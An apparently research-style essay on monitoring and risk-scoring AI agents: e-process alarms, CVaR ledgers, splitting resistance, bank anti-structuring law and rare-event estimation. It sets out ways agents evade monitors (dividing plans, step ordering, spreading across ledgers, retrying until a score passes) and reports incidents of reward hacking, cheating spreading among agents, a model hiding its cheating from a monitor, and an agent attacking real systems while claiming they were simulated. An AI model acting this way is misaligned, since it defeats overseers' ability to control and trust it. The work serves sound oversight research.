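Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of steps in harmless runs and 1% in harmful ones, independently. Each flag multiplies M by 10, and each step without a flag multiplies it by 0.991. With α = 5%, the alarm sounds when M reaches 20. Two flags within about the first 170 steps are enough to set it off, but one isn't. At most 5% of harmless runs ever set off the alarm, whereas the monitor flags at least one step in 99.3% of them. However, a harmful run typically continues for a few hundred steps before the alarm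 sounds.

This test is slow to catch a run that turns harmful late, because the earlier clean steps count in the run's favor. After 1,000 steps without a flag, M has fallen to about 0.0001, and it then takes six flags in a row to set off the alarm. The overseer can reduce this problem by starting a separate test at every step and averaging them, because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. With equal weights over 5,000 possible starting points, three flags in a row are enough after the same 1,000 steps.

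Ville's inequality requires the true ratio, which nobody knows for a real agent. E-valuator estimates it from past runs, using a simple statistical model for each step that predicts success from the scores so far. Since the estimate may be wrong, the method replaces the threshold of 1/α. It records the highest value of M in each of a separate set of successful runs, and sets the threshold so that few such runs would cross it. The false-alarm rate is then at most α with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This takes at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs. With the split between α and δ that Sadhuka and colleagues use, an overall rate of 5% needs 116 runs and 0.1% needs about 10,000.

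They tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions, where a failing run is one that ends in a wrong answer. On one set, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the results were:

| Method | Failing runs caught | Successful runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own scores | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
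| Monitor's own scores with a threshold set on past runs | 36% | 12% |

E-valuator stayed within the permitted false-alarm rate on all six sets, and no other method that did so caught more failing runs. On a set of mathematics problems, it stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. These runs are short, and an overseer of a company's agents could hardly accept false-alarm rates of 30% or 40%. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that E-valuator could be used in future to detect harmful runs.

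DreamGuard and PrefixGuard also set their thresholds using the highest score in each successful or safe run. This only works if new runs resemble the ones used to set the thresholds, including in length, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high score. When Lin and colleagues moved DreamGuard to another benchmark without adjusting its thresholds, its false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 29.4%.

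Limiting a monitor's false alarms does not limit the harm it misses, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses would limit the rate of missed failures instead. Setting the threshold would then require hundreds or thousands of harmful runs, which few companies have.

### Likelihood and severity

Most of these monitors estimate the probability that something is wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their model predicts the likelihood of a violation but not its type. It also doesn't predict the size of the harm. Suppose one run has a 5% chance of a loss of 1, such as a misdirected internal email, and another has a 0.5% chance of a loss of 1,000. An overseer that stops any run with more than a 2% chance of loss would stop the first and allow the second. The CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes is 1 for the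 first run and 100 for the second.

A probability can be turned into a tail score given an upper limit C on the loss from a violation. If nothing else causes a loss and p is the chance of a violation in the rest of the run, the CVaR is at most C × min(1, p/α), where α is the tail share, as for a run-ending loss. This only works if p is a real probability, which rules out a combined score like DreamGuard's. The bound also shows how small p has to be when the possible loss is large. Dhodapkar and Pishori call technical tasks inherently safer in their tests because the chance of a violation within five steps stays below 5%. But if a violation meant losing a customer database, with a loss of 1,000, then at α = 5% a 4% chance of violation would mean the CVaR could be as high as 800.

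## Which rules hold up when a plan is divided into small steps

An agent can often do the same work with one script or with fifty commands. If the fifty commands get a lower risk score, the overseer rewards the agent for dividing its work. People can exploit this too, and AI developers have reported misuse by users who divided a harmful task into separate requests.

### One disaster, whole and in fifty pieces

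Call a series of smaller steps a division of a plan if it ends in the same losses, with the same probabilities, as the plan carried out in a single action. A scoring rule has splitting resistance if two things are true of every plan and every division of it:

- The division's total score is at least as high as the plan's score as a single action.
- An overseer that would refuse the single action refuses at least one step of the division.

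The total score is the sum of the charges for a ledger, and the score of the divided run for a measure that covers the whole run. An overseer that scores each step alone has no total, so only the second condition applies to it.

Take a disaster that costs L and ends the run. An agent can risk it in one action, with a probability of 4.88%, or over 50 steps that each carry a 0.1% chance, which comes to the same 4.88%. With α = 5%, the scores are:

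| Rule | One action | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of each step, without memory | 0.98L | 0.02L per step |
| Static CVaR | 0.98L | 0.98L |
| Recursive CVaR | 0.98L | 0.64L |
| Entropic risk, γL = 3 | 0.22L | 0.22L |
| Ledger that charges each step's CVaR | 0.98L | 1.00L |

With any limit between 0.02L and 0.98L, the overseer without memory refuses the single dangerous action but allows all fifty steps, because each one is nearly harmless on its own.

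Static CVaR depends only on the final losses and their probabilities, so dividing a plan into steps doesn't change its score. But the overseer has to keep the standard it set at the start. If the agent asks for 25 steps, completes them without a loss and then asks for 25 more, an overseer that applies the 5% level anew to each request scores each one at 0.49L.

Recursive CVaR falls as a plan is divided because it counts survival as part of the bad tail at every step. Most of the drop comes from the first few divisions. The score is 0.74L with two equal steps and 0.67L with five, and it never falls below 0.63L however many equal steps are used.

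Entropic risk stays the same because its static and recursive forms agree. With γL = 10, both scores would be 0.70L.

The ledger total is slightly higher for the fifty steps than for the single action because it counts every step in full, even though the agent reaches the later steps only if the earlier ones avoid disaster. With a budget of 0.9L, the ledger rule blocks the single action but allows 45 of the 50 steps, which together carry a 4.4% chance of disaster. This meets the definition because the overseer does refuse a step. It is also reasonable here, since the agent has taken no more risk than the budget allows, but it would be a poor outcome for a database migration that does the most harm when left nine-tenths finished.

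VaR is 0 in both columns, so it passes this test even though its score doesn't reflect the disaster. With 60 steps, the total probability is 5.8% and VaR scores the single action L, but recursive VaR still scores the sixty steps 0.

Time consistency and splitting resistance are therefore different properties. Time consistency is about how scores of the same run compare at different moments, while splitting resistance is about how scores of two different runs compare at the same moment. Dividing the plan doesn't lower its score under static CVaR, which is not time-consistent, but lowers it by a third under recursive CVaR, which is. Entropic risk has both properties. So does the strict measure that Iancu and colleagues identified, which never falls below static CVaR, but it has to assume the worst case in most states to achieve this.

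The ledger does not work as well for every plan. In the data table example, the agent's total charge is 0.8 lower if it searches and writes in separate commands instead of one script, because each charge is based on what the agent has just learned.

### Charges that depend only on the total

Chen proves that dividing a plan into small steps does not lower its total charge if the ledger calculates charges in a particular way. The theorem applies inside a boundary that a contract defines in advance. A boundary might cover one legal entity, one rolling time window, one category of action and one currency.

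Let E be the agent's cumulative exposure inside the boundary, a running total such as dollars paid or records deleted. It can also be a list of several such totals. Let Φ be a potential, meaning a function that starts at Φ(0) = 0 and never falls as exposure grows. If an action adds ΔE to the exposure, the ledger charges

Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

The no-splitting theorem says that over any series of actions inside the boundary,

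sum of the charges = Φ(exposure at the end) − Φ(exposure at the start)

The proof takes one line. The exposure after one action is the exposure before the next, so the charges are

(Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)) + (Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)) + … + (Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(Eₙ₋₁))

and everything cancels except Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(E₀). Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. The number of actions, their sizes and their order make no difference.

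Chen's repaired rule for small payments has this form, with Φ = 1.5 × max(total paid − 50, 0). Suppose an agent pays a customer $30, then $120, then $350. The running total is $30, then $150, then $500, so Φ is 0, then 150, then 675. The charges are the increases in Φ, which are 0, 150 and 525. They add up to 675, the same as the charge for a single payment of $500.

The same method can make a ledger reproduce static CVaR for the disaster in the table. Probabilities don't simply add, but −log(1 − p) does, so the ledger can use that as the exposure of an action with a chance p of disaster. The potential is then

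Φ(E) = (L/α) × (1 − exp(−E))

as long as the total probability stays below α. The first of the fifty steps costs 0.020L and the last 0.019L, and the total is 0.98L, exactly as for the single action.

These charges fall slightly as exposure grows. Chen notes that higher charges for later actions require a convex potential, one that gets steeper as exposure rises. The theorem holds for either shape, and even for a potential that is zero everywhere, so it can't show whether the charges are high enough.

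### What the running total leaves out

The theorem is pure arithmetic. Whether it protects anyone depends on Chen's assumption that the agent's history inside the boundary affects the probabilities of the final loss only through the cumulative exposure. Relevant facts from outside the boundary go into a separate variable, which the agent must not be able to reset by dividing an action, opening a new session, renaming what it does or working through another agent. Chen warns that naive boundaries fail this requirement by default.

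The assumption fails inside a boundary when order matters. Suppose one agent emails a supplier and then opens the customer file, while a second agent opens the file and then sends the email. Only the second agent's email can contain customer data. If exposure counts files opened and emails sent, both agents end with the same totals, and every potential gives them the same score. That score is too high for the first agent or too low for the second. An agent that knows the scores can look for the harmful order with the lowest one.

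A designer can fix this case by counting emails sent after the agent has read sensitive data. But someone has to think of each such combination first, while a monitor that reads the whole history can catch combinations no one listed.

Chen also assumes that the ledger updates the total before it calculates the charge for the next action. If it doesn't, the same problem can arise. For example, if ten agents each submit a $50 coupon at the same moment and the ledger calculates all ten charges from a total of zero, it charges nothing for any of them, although the combined charge should be 675. The ledger has to calculate the charges one at a time or add each amount to the total as soon as it quotes a charge.

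The theorem gives no protection when a plan is split across ledgers. If the agent spreads the fifty dangerous steps over ten sessions, each with its own ledger, each ledger records only 0.10L of the full 1.00L.

A convex potential makes this kind of division more attractive. Under the payment rule, the total charge is 675 for sending $500 to one customer account, 600 for sending $250 to each of two accounts, and zero for sending $50 to each of ten accounts. The steeper charges that discourage a large total within one boundary therefore also encourage an agent to spread that total across several. With a linear potential, the total charge would be the same however many accounts the agent used, but each account would still have a fresh budget.

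Chen's remedies all concern how to draw the boundary. Chen says the contract should combine accounts under common control, use rolling time windows, link related parties and related categories of action, and convert currencies and assets to a common measure. Auditors should also check that operators don't relabel equivalent actions. In the companion paper, Chen has the program classify an action by its properties, such as whether it overwrites data or binds an outsider, rather than by the tool's name. The cap below which payments are exempt does not rise with the budget, since otherwise a large budget could exempt large refunds.

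In May 2026, Chen was still preparing a further paper on a proof that such rules hold against an operator who tries to get around them. Bank regulators have had to write rules of this kind for decades.

### How US law adds up cash

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report have a reason to split large transactions into smaller ones. The federal regulation in eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat all its domestic branches as one. The bank must also treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that either the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day.

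*Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), shows when banks must add transactions together. In its main example, someone deposits $5,000 in cash into a personal account and, later the same day, $6,000 into an employer's account. If the bank knows that the same person made both deposits, it must report the combined $11,000.

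Companies with a common owner are harder to judge, and FinCEN says no universal rule determines whether they are independent. It presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, so a bank should not add up their cash transactions merely because one person owns them. The bank can overturn the presumption if the facts contradict it, for instance if the businesses share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays another's bills. Once the bank decides that they are not independent, it must add up their transactions from then on.

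A one-day window is easy to evade, so a second law covers transactions that the daily total misses. Govinfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to arrange transactions in order to evade the report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

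The definition of structuring quoted by FFIEC, a council of US bank supervisors, covers any amount, any number of institutions and any number of days. FinCEN gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several days. The bank does not have to add these deposits together, but the customer is still structuring if the purpose is to avoid the report.

Some windows are much longer than a day. Under the regulations printed in GPO (2013), a business other than a bank must add up related cash payments it receives over twelve months and report them within 15 days of the total passing $10,000.

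PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was considering higher reporting thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer. An overseer could likewise give a higher limit to an agent with a long clean record. But such a record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, and a harmful plan needs fewer pieces to stay below a higher limit.

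### Dividing a position to lower its measured risk

Cash rules add up amounts. Banks and insurers also have to hold capital in proportion to a risk measure, and they can try to lower the requirement by dividing one risk among several subsidiaries. Wang (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage of Risk Measures*, studied how much they can save. Suppose a firm divides a total loss X into parts that add up to X. It saves

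ρ(X) − (ρ(X₁) + ρ(X₂) + … + ρ(Xₙ))

and the regulatory arbitrage of the measure ρ is the largest saving that any division can achieve. The lecture notes *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement* (2016) set out Wang's results.

VaR does worst because dividing a loss can reduce the required capital to zero. Suppose a firm is certain to lose 1,000. It can divide the possible outcomes into 21 equally likely scenarios and set up 21 subsidiaries, each of which bears the whole loss in a different scenario. Each subsidiary then has a 4.76% chance of losing 1,000. This is below the 5% threshold, so each has a VaR of 0 and the firm needs no capital for a certain loss. *The VaR at risk* (2021) likewise finds that a holding company can bring its total VaR capital to zero if it can create subsidiaries freely.

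Side bets between the subsidiaries can push the sum of their VaRs below zero. Suppose there are 21 scenarios, and each subsidiary's bet gains 1 in all but one of them and loses 20 in that one. The bets cancel exactly across the firm, but each lowers a subsidiary's VaR by 1. The firm can make the bets as large as it likes, so it can lower the sum without limit.

Wang proves that convex risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of the losses limit how much dividing a risk can lower its total score, and that only coherent ones prevent any reduction. CVaR is coherent, so the parts can never score less in total than the whole. In the example with 21 subsidiaries, the parts score 20,000 in total and the whole scores 1,000. But in Wang's setting, the firm divides the risk and every part is scored at the same moment. Coherence doesn't prevent a lower total when the overseer learns something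 between one part and the next, as it does with the data table.

Entropic risk is convex but not coherent, so dividing a position can lower its score. Suppose an agent has to send $1 million (L) to an account that has a 4.88% chance of belonging to a fraudster. With γL = 3, a single transfer scores 0.22L. If the agent instead sends fifty transfers of $20,000 before anyone learns who owns the account, each scores 0.0010L on its own, for a total of 0.05L. As the transfers get smaller, the total approaches the expected loss, and Wang's results imply it can't go lower.

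This is consistent with the table, where the fifty steps divided the chance of disaster and the overseer scored the run as a whole. Here the transfers divide the amount, all fifty succeed or fail together, and the overseer adds up separate scores. The no-splitting theorem suggests that the ledger should record how much each transfer raises the entropic score of everything sent so far. The first entry is then 0.001L, the last is 0.010L, and the total is 0.22L again. This requires the overseer to know that the transfers share one cause.

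The parts may also be scored with different risk measures. *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (Righi and Moresco, 2020) extends the analysis to that case, with no limit on the number of parts. A similar situation arises when an agent's work passes through several systems, each with its own overseer. If one overseer scores risk by expected loss and another by CVaR, the agent gets the lowest total score by sending all the risky work to the first.

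European insurance rules rely on value at risk (VaR). *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* (2017) proves that a sophisticated firm can circumvent such rules completely unless the regulator also calculates the capital requirement from the whole group's consolidated balance sheet. An overseer of agents can similarly score a whole account or company as well as each session.

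### Drawing a boundary around agents

FinCEN's evidence for common control applies easily to agents, which probably belong in one boundary if they share an owner, a set of passwords, a payment account or a memory. Unlike FinCEN, though, an overseer should arguably presume that related sessions belong together until someone shows otherwise, because opening another session takes far less time and money than incorporating a company. The drawback is that unrelated jobs for one large customer would draw on the same budget.

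Rolling windows also carry over to AI agents, and they work better than the bank's business day. Two deposits of $9,900, one just before the end of a business day and one just after, are counted in separate totals, but a rolling 24-hour window would count them together. An agent or user can still wait until a rolling window has passed. A longer window forces a longer wait, but it also keeps harmless work in the total for longer.

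Banks can add up transactions so broadly partly because the result is only a report, and the customer still makes the deposit. A ledger that adds up too much blocks useful work, so an overseer might use a wide boundary to decide when to alert a person and a narrower one to decide when to refuse.

The ban on structuring depends on purpose, which is easier to infer for people than for agents. A customer who repeatedly deposits $9,900 is acting oddly, but agents normally work in small steps, so the size of an agent's steps is weak evidence of what it is trying to achieve. A company could still forbid users to divide requests in order to avoid a check, and close the accounts of those who do.

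The hardest thing to carry over from banking to AI agents is the unit of measurement. A bank can add $6,000 to $5,000, but a designer must assign numbers to a deleted table and a misdirected email before adding them. Whatever numbers the designer picks, an agent can look for harm they undervalue. If exposure is the number of records deleted, ten irreplaceable records count for less than a thousand old log entries. If each kind of harm has its own total, the agent can do a little of each without exceeding any limit.

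Chen's reserves are in dollars, so different harms can be added up in the ledger, but only after someone has estimated what each would cost. Where no estimate is credible, an overseer could count irreversible actions instead. Dividing an action into smaller steps can't lower that count, but merging several actions into one can, because a single command that deletes a thousand tables counts once. The overseer therefore also needs some measure of size, even a crude one such as the number of files or people affected.

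## Whether tail risk over long runs can be estimated

A designer who has decided how bad each kind of harm would be still needs to know how likely it is. The worked examples so far assumed these probabilities. For a real agent, the most important probabilities are those of events that almost never occur in tests, and every numerical score depends on them. CVaR is calculated directly from them, a ledger's charges are based on them, and estimating an entropic score can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with γ.

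### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance p of disaster in each trial, and n independent trials pass without one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a p above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

If n trials pass without a disaster, they rule out a hazard above about 3/n per trial with 95% confidence. Ruling out a hazard above 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials if none ends in disaster, and about 474,000 if one does. If each trial is a 12-hour run like Moonshot's, 300,000 trials take about 410 years of agent time, though many can run in parallel.

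The CVaR of a run-ending disaster of size C is at most C × p/α, so with α = 5%, n clean runs show, with 95% confidence, that

CVaR ≤ 60C/n

Sixty clean runs prove nothing, because the bound is then C itself. Six thousand bring it down to 1% of C.

These figures assume that the testers fix n in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that testers often decide along the way what to try next and when to stop, which invalidates the usual calculations. For example, developers might patch the agent after each disaster and start counting again. If the patches do nothing and the hazard is exactly 1 in 100,000, each new count has a 5% chance of reaching 300,000 without a disaster. Over 14 counts, at least one is more likely than not to get there.

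Zhou and colleagues use e-processes, like the ones that limit a monitor's false alarms, so that testers can stop at any time. Testers sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations. But the tests are designed to find a common kind of task on which the system does badly, which is far easier to detect than a 1 in 100,000 hazard.

### Making disasters common in a simulation

Red-teamers can often provoke a disaster on purpose, but, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes, that doesn't reveal how often it would happen otherwise. Importance sampling can. Testers simulate an altered agent that causes the disaster often, then correct for the alteration:

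estimated chance = average over the simulated runs of D × p(run) / q(run)

Here D is 1 if the run ends in disaster and 0 otherwise, p(run) is the probability that the real agent would produce that run, and q(run) is the probability that the altered agent would. If one in ten of the altered agent's runs is a disaster, and each disastrous run is 10,000 times as likely under the altered agent as under the real one, the estimate is 1 in 100,000. A few hundred runs of the altered agent can then replace hundreds of thousands of runs of the real one. The estimate is right on average if the altered agent can produce every disastrous run that the real one can.

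In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build the altered agent by changing the language model's weights. They train the model to make the disaster more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to check, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. On the smaller of their two models, 128 samples usually gave an estimate within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

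Both models were small, and each estimate was for a fixed prompt. Long runs are harder because the correction p(run)/q(run) multiplies one factor per step. Suppose the real agent is 0.1% more likely than the altered one to take each step of some disastrous route. Over 5,000 steps, the correction reaches 148. With a 1% difference per step, the correction is about 4 × 10²¹. Such a route will almost never appear in the simulation, and the estimate will look stable without it. Yang and colleagues warn that testers can't rule out a missing important route from the runs they have seen.

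*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the corrections by mixing in runs of the real agent. If these make up a tenth of all runs, no correction can exceed 10. However, any route the altered agent misses will appear only in that tenth, so finding it takes ten times as many runs as ordinary sampling.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of an altered one. They use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished outputs are likely to reach the event, and repeatedly shift effort towards those. For an agent, this means restarting runs from saved states, which again requires a sandbox. No simulation can reveal a disaster whose cause it leaves out.

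### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can also measure how close an agent comes to disaster and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for prompts. They measure the probability p that a model gives a harmful answer to each test prompt, even if p is tiny, and convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a threshold ψ is roughly linear in ψ, following aψ + b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to prompts too rare to appear in the test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten.

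Such forecasts assume that the line stays straight and that the test includes the kinds of task with the highest scores (Schwarzer and Niekum, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026). The second assumption fails easily. If one task in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. On real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

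They fix this by fine-tuning the model until its failures follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst risks. Applying the approach to long runs would take much more compute. A tester can often calculate p for a short answer directly from the model's output probabilities, but would have to repeat a 5,000-step task many times to estimate it.

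### Bounds that need no model of the tail

Conformal methods make no assumption about the shape of the tail. Like the threshold that Opoku and Banahene set on past runs, they only require exchangeability. *Consilience* (2026), which applies them to groups of reasoning agents, states the usual rule. Given n past scores and an error allowance ε, take the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

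A new score exceeds that value with probability at most ε. Since k can't be larger than n, the rule needs at least 1/ε − 1 past scores.

Chen sets the ledger's reserves this way. If an operator spreads a 5% allowance evenly over 10,000 steps, each step gets an allowance of 1 in 200,000, so the rule needs about 200,000 examples. Even with that many, the reserve is just the largest loss among them. The operator can reuse one set of examples for every step only if every step resembles those examples, so a set of 200,000 file reads would not work for a database migration.

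Making a separate guarantee for each step accounts for most of the past runs needed. To bound the total loss of a whole run, with a 5% chance of exceeding the bound, it is enough to take the worst loss from 19 past runs. But this bounds only the VaR, and if 1% of runs end in catastrophe, 83% of such sets of 19 runs contain no catastrophes.

### Controlling CVaR while conditions change

Exchangeability fails when an agent's work changes or someone adapts to the overseer. In June 2026, Catherine Chen and three co-authors (no connection with the ledger) published a method for these conditions. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, don't try to estimate the tail at all. They adjust the overseer's strictness after every round, using a running guess z of the threshold in the CVaR formula:

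1. Observe the round's loss and calculate z + (1/α) × max(loss − z, 0).
2. If the result is above the target CVaR, become stricter, and if it is below, relax. The size of the change is proportional to the difference.
3. Move z towards the value that would have made the results so far as low as possible.

For any sequence of bounded losses, even one that an opponent chooses after seeing the current setting, they prove that after T rounds

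CVaR of the T losses ≤ target + K/√T

where K is a constant. The overseer must see each loss before the next round, and the strictest setting must reduce the loss to its minimum.

The guarantee covers the long-run record. With α = 5% and losses between 0 and 1, the constants in the proof give a K of about 114. For a target of 0.1, the bound is uninformative for roughly the first 16,000 rounds because it is above 1, the maximum loss. In the paper's tests, the method settled much faster.

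It guarantees nothing about any single run. If each round is a run, the worst 5% of 10,000 rounds consists of 500 runs, so one run with the maximum loss adds at most 0.002 to the CVaR. Fifty such runs would still meet a target of 0.1 if nothing else went wrong. In a test on US share prices from 1991 to 2025, the average CVaR stayed close to the target, but it rose during the 2008 crisis and other crashes. This may be acceptable for an investor or for someone overseeing many small harms, but it is little help when a single run could do irreversible damage, such as destroying a company's customer database.

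### One false belief in 1,880 actions

The most serious difficulty is that steps depend on one another. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in its cybersecurity tests describes a run of about 1,880 actions by Claude Mythos 5. The prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The agent uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database. Throughout the run, the agent wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

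Anthropic showed the outputs the agent had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the agent clearly drew that conclusion for only three outputs, about 1%. Anthropic doubts that the agent's stated belief that the systems were not real was entirely genuine, but this belief accompanied harmful actions throughout the run. Scoring each step in isolation would therefore not have measured the risk of the full run.

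A simple model shows what a shared cause does to the usual formulas. Suppose an agent misunderstands its surroundings in one run out of 1,000. In such a run, each step has a 1% chance of a loss L, and in all other runs nothing goes wrong. The average chance of a loss per step is then 1 in 100,000. Over 5,000 steps, with losses that add up:

| | Independent steps | Shared misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
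| Chance of any loss | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss | 0.05L | 0.05L |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | 1L | 1L |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% of runs | 2L | 50L |

The product formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, puts the chance of any loss at 4.9%, and the sum formula puts it at 5%. Both figures are about fifty times too high, yet an overseer who assumed independence would treat a run with fifty losses as practically impossible. The sum is still a valid upper limit at the start of the run. After the first loss, however, the chance of another at the next step is 1%, a thousand times the average, so a ledger's reserves cover the losses only if the reserves rise to match the higher risk.

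Dependence also undermines the evidence from the 300,000 clean trials. If those trials are steps from sixty runs of 5,000, there is a 94% chance that none of the runs contains the misunderstanding. That clean record would seem to rule out a hazard above 1 in 100,000, although the evidence amounts to only sixty trials. Counting whole runs as trials avoids this mistake, but runs can share causes too. The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and in one incident, four separate runs attacked the same real company.

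In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each batch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping the attack, the model would stop within 500 actions 94% of the time. If the other 94.5% of runs would never stop, the figure would remain 5.5%. Anthropic says it does not know which case is closer to the truth.

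### Agents that copy each other

One agent's behaviour can also depend on another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule against cheating. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

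Each network had 191 agents that Vaid had not planted. If each had independently had a 2% chance of cheating, about four would have cheated, and ten or more would rarely have done so. Where the planted honest agents posted no warnings, cheating reached 30%, or about 57 agents, after three rounds.

These numbers don't carry over directly to other systems. The network experiment used a single model, and when Vaid moved the same networks to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested outside the networks, never cheated. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents in a real incident may have found one another's exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Part of the apparent spread could therefore reflect a shared disposition. Both spread and a shared disposition produce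 clusters of failures, but separating the agents would prevent only the spread.

Agents that never exchange messages can still influence one another through a shared store of work. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a way to make unproven theorems pass an automatic checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a common library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. An overseer who assessed each agent separately would have had no reason to add these failures together.

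### When the score itself is wrong

Language models often score the steps, and their errors can have the same cause as the harm. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions because the agent's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written about the harm it had noticed.

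A common calculation, multiplying the rate of harmful runs by a monitor's miss rate in tests, can underestimate how often harmful runs go undetected. Suppose one run in 1,000 turns harmful and the monitor misses 2% of harmful runs in tests. The calculation gives one undetected harmful run in 50,000. If the misunderstanding that makes a run harmful also misleads the monitor, the true rate is close to one in 1,000.

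Errors get worse when an agent can choose among scored actions. Suppose ten actions are equally risky, and their scores are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The lowest score will be about five times too low. An agent that keeps proposing alternatives until one passes will tend to find actions whose scores are too low, even if it isn't searching for them. Chen's tests showed that models differ in how often they try again after a refusal.

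An agent may also behave differently once it knows how the overseer decides. Vaid found that 4 of 68 agents cheated when they saw an empty team record and no information about acceptance. Among agents who worked alone and read one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. A failure rate measured before agents learn the rule may therefore be far below the rate afterwards. Training against the score can do more lasting damage. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which agents trained strongly to satisfy a monitor kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

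### What a rough bound can do

A defender of numerical scores can reply that an overseer doesn't need accurate probabilities, because a rough, cautious bound can be enough to rank actions and decide which ones a person or a stronger model should review. If every score is too high by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it trusts its model graders more for comparisons between conditions than for absolute rates.

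Its search for further incidents supports the reply. A first filter searched about 481 million transcripts for crude signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The filter didn't estimate probabilities, but it cut the number of transcripts to review by a factor of about fifty. However, an earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. A rough filter has to err heavily towards inclusion, which is practical when a model does the reviewing. This filter was also applied only after the harm was done.

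The ordering is less reliable when the bounds rest on different amounts of evidence. For example, suppose a new tool can lose at most $1,000 and has 60 clean trials, while a deletion command can lose $1 million and has 600,000. The formula 60C/n gives $1,000 for the tool and $100 for the command. This order is sensible for deciding what to test next but dangerous for choosing what to allow, because a single cause that never arose in the tests could make the $100 figure too low by a factor of 10,000.

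Rough bounds on the hazard of each step also add up to a large bound over a long run. After 300,000 trials of a single step without a disaster, the upper bound on its hazard is 1 in 100,000. Over 5,000 steps with this bound, the total is 5%, which is enough to put the CVaR of a run-ending disaster at its maximum, C. An overseer can therefore use such bounds to send actions for review, but not to show that a long run is safe.

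Reducing C seems worth the effort, because cutting it to a tenth lowers the bound as much as ten times as many clean runs would. Engineers can often reduce C with transfer limits, narrower permissions or backups that the agent can't reach. These measures still help when every step fails for the same reason.
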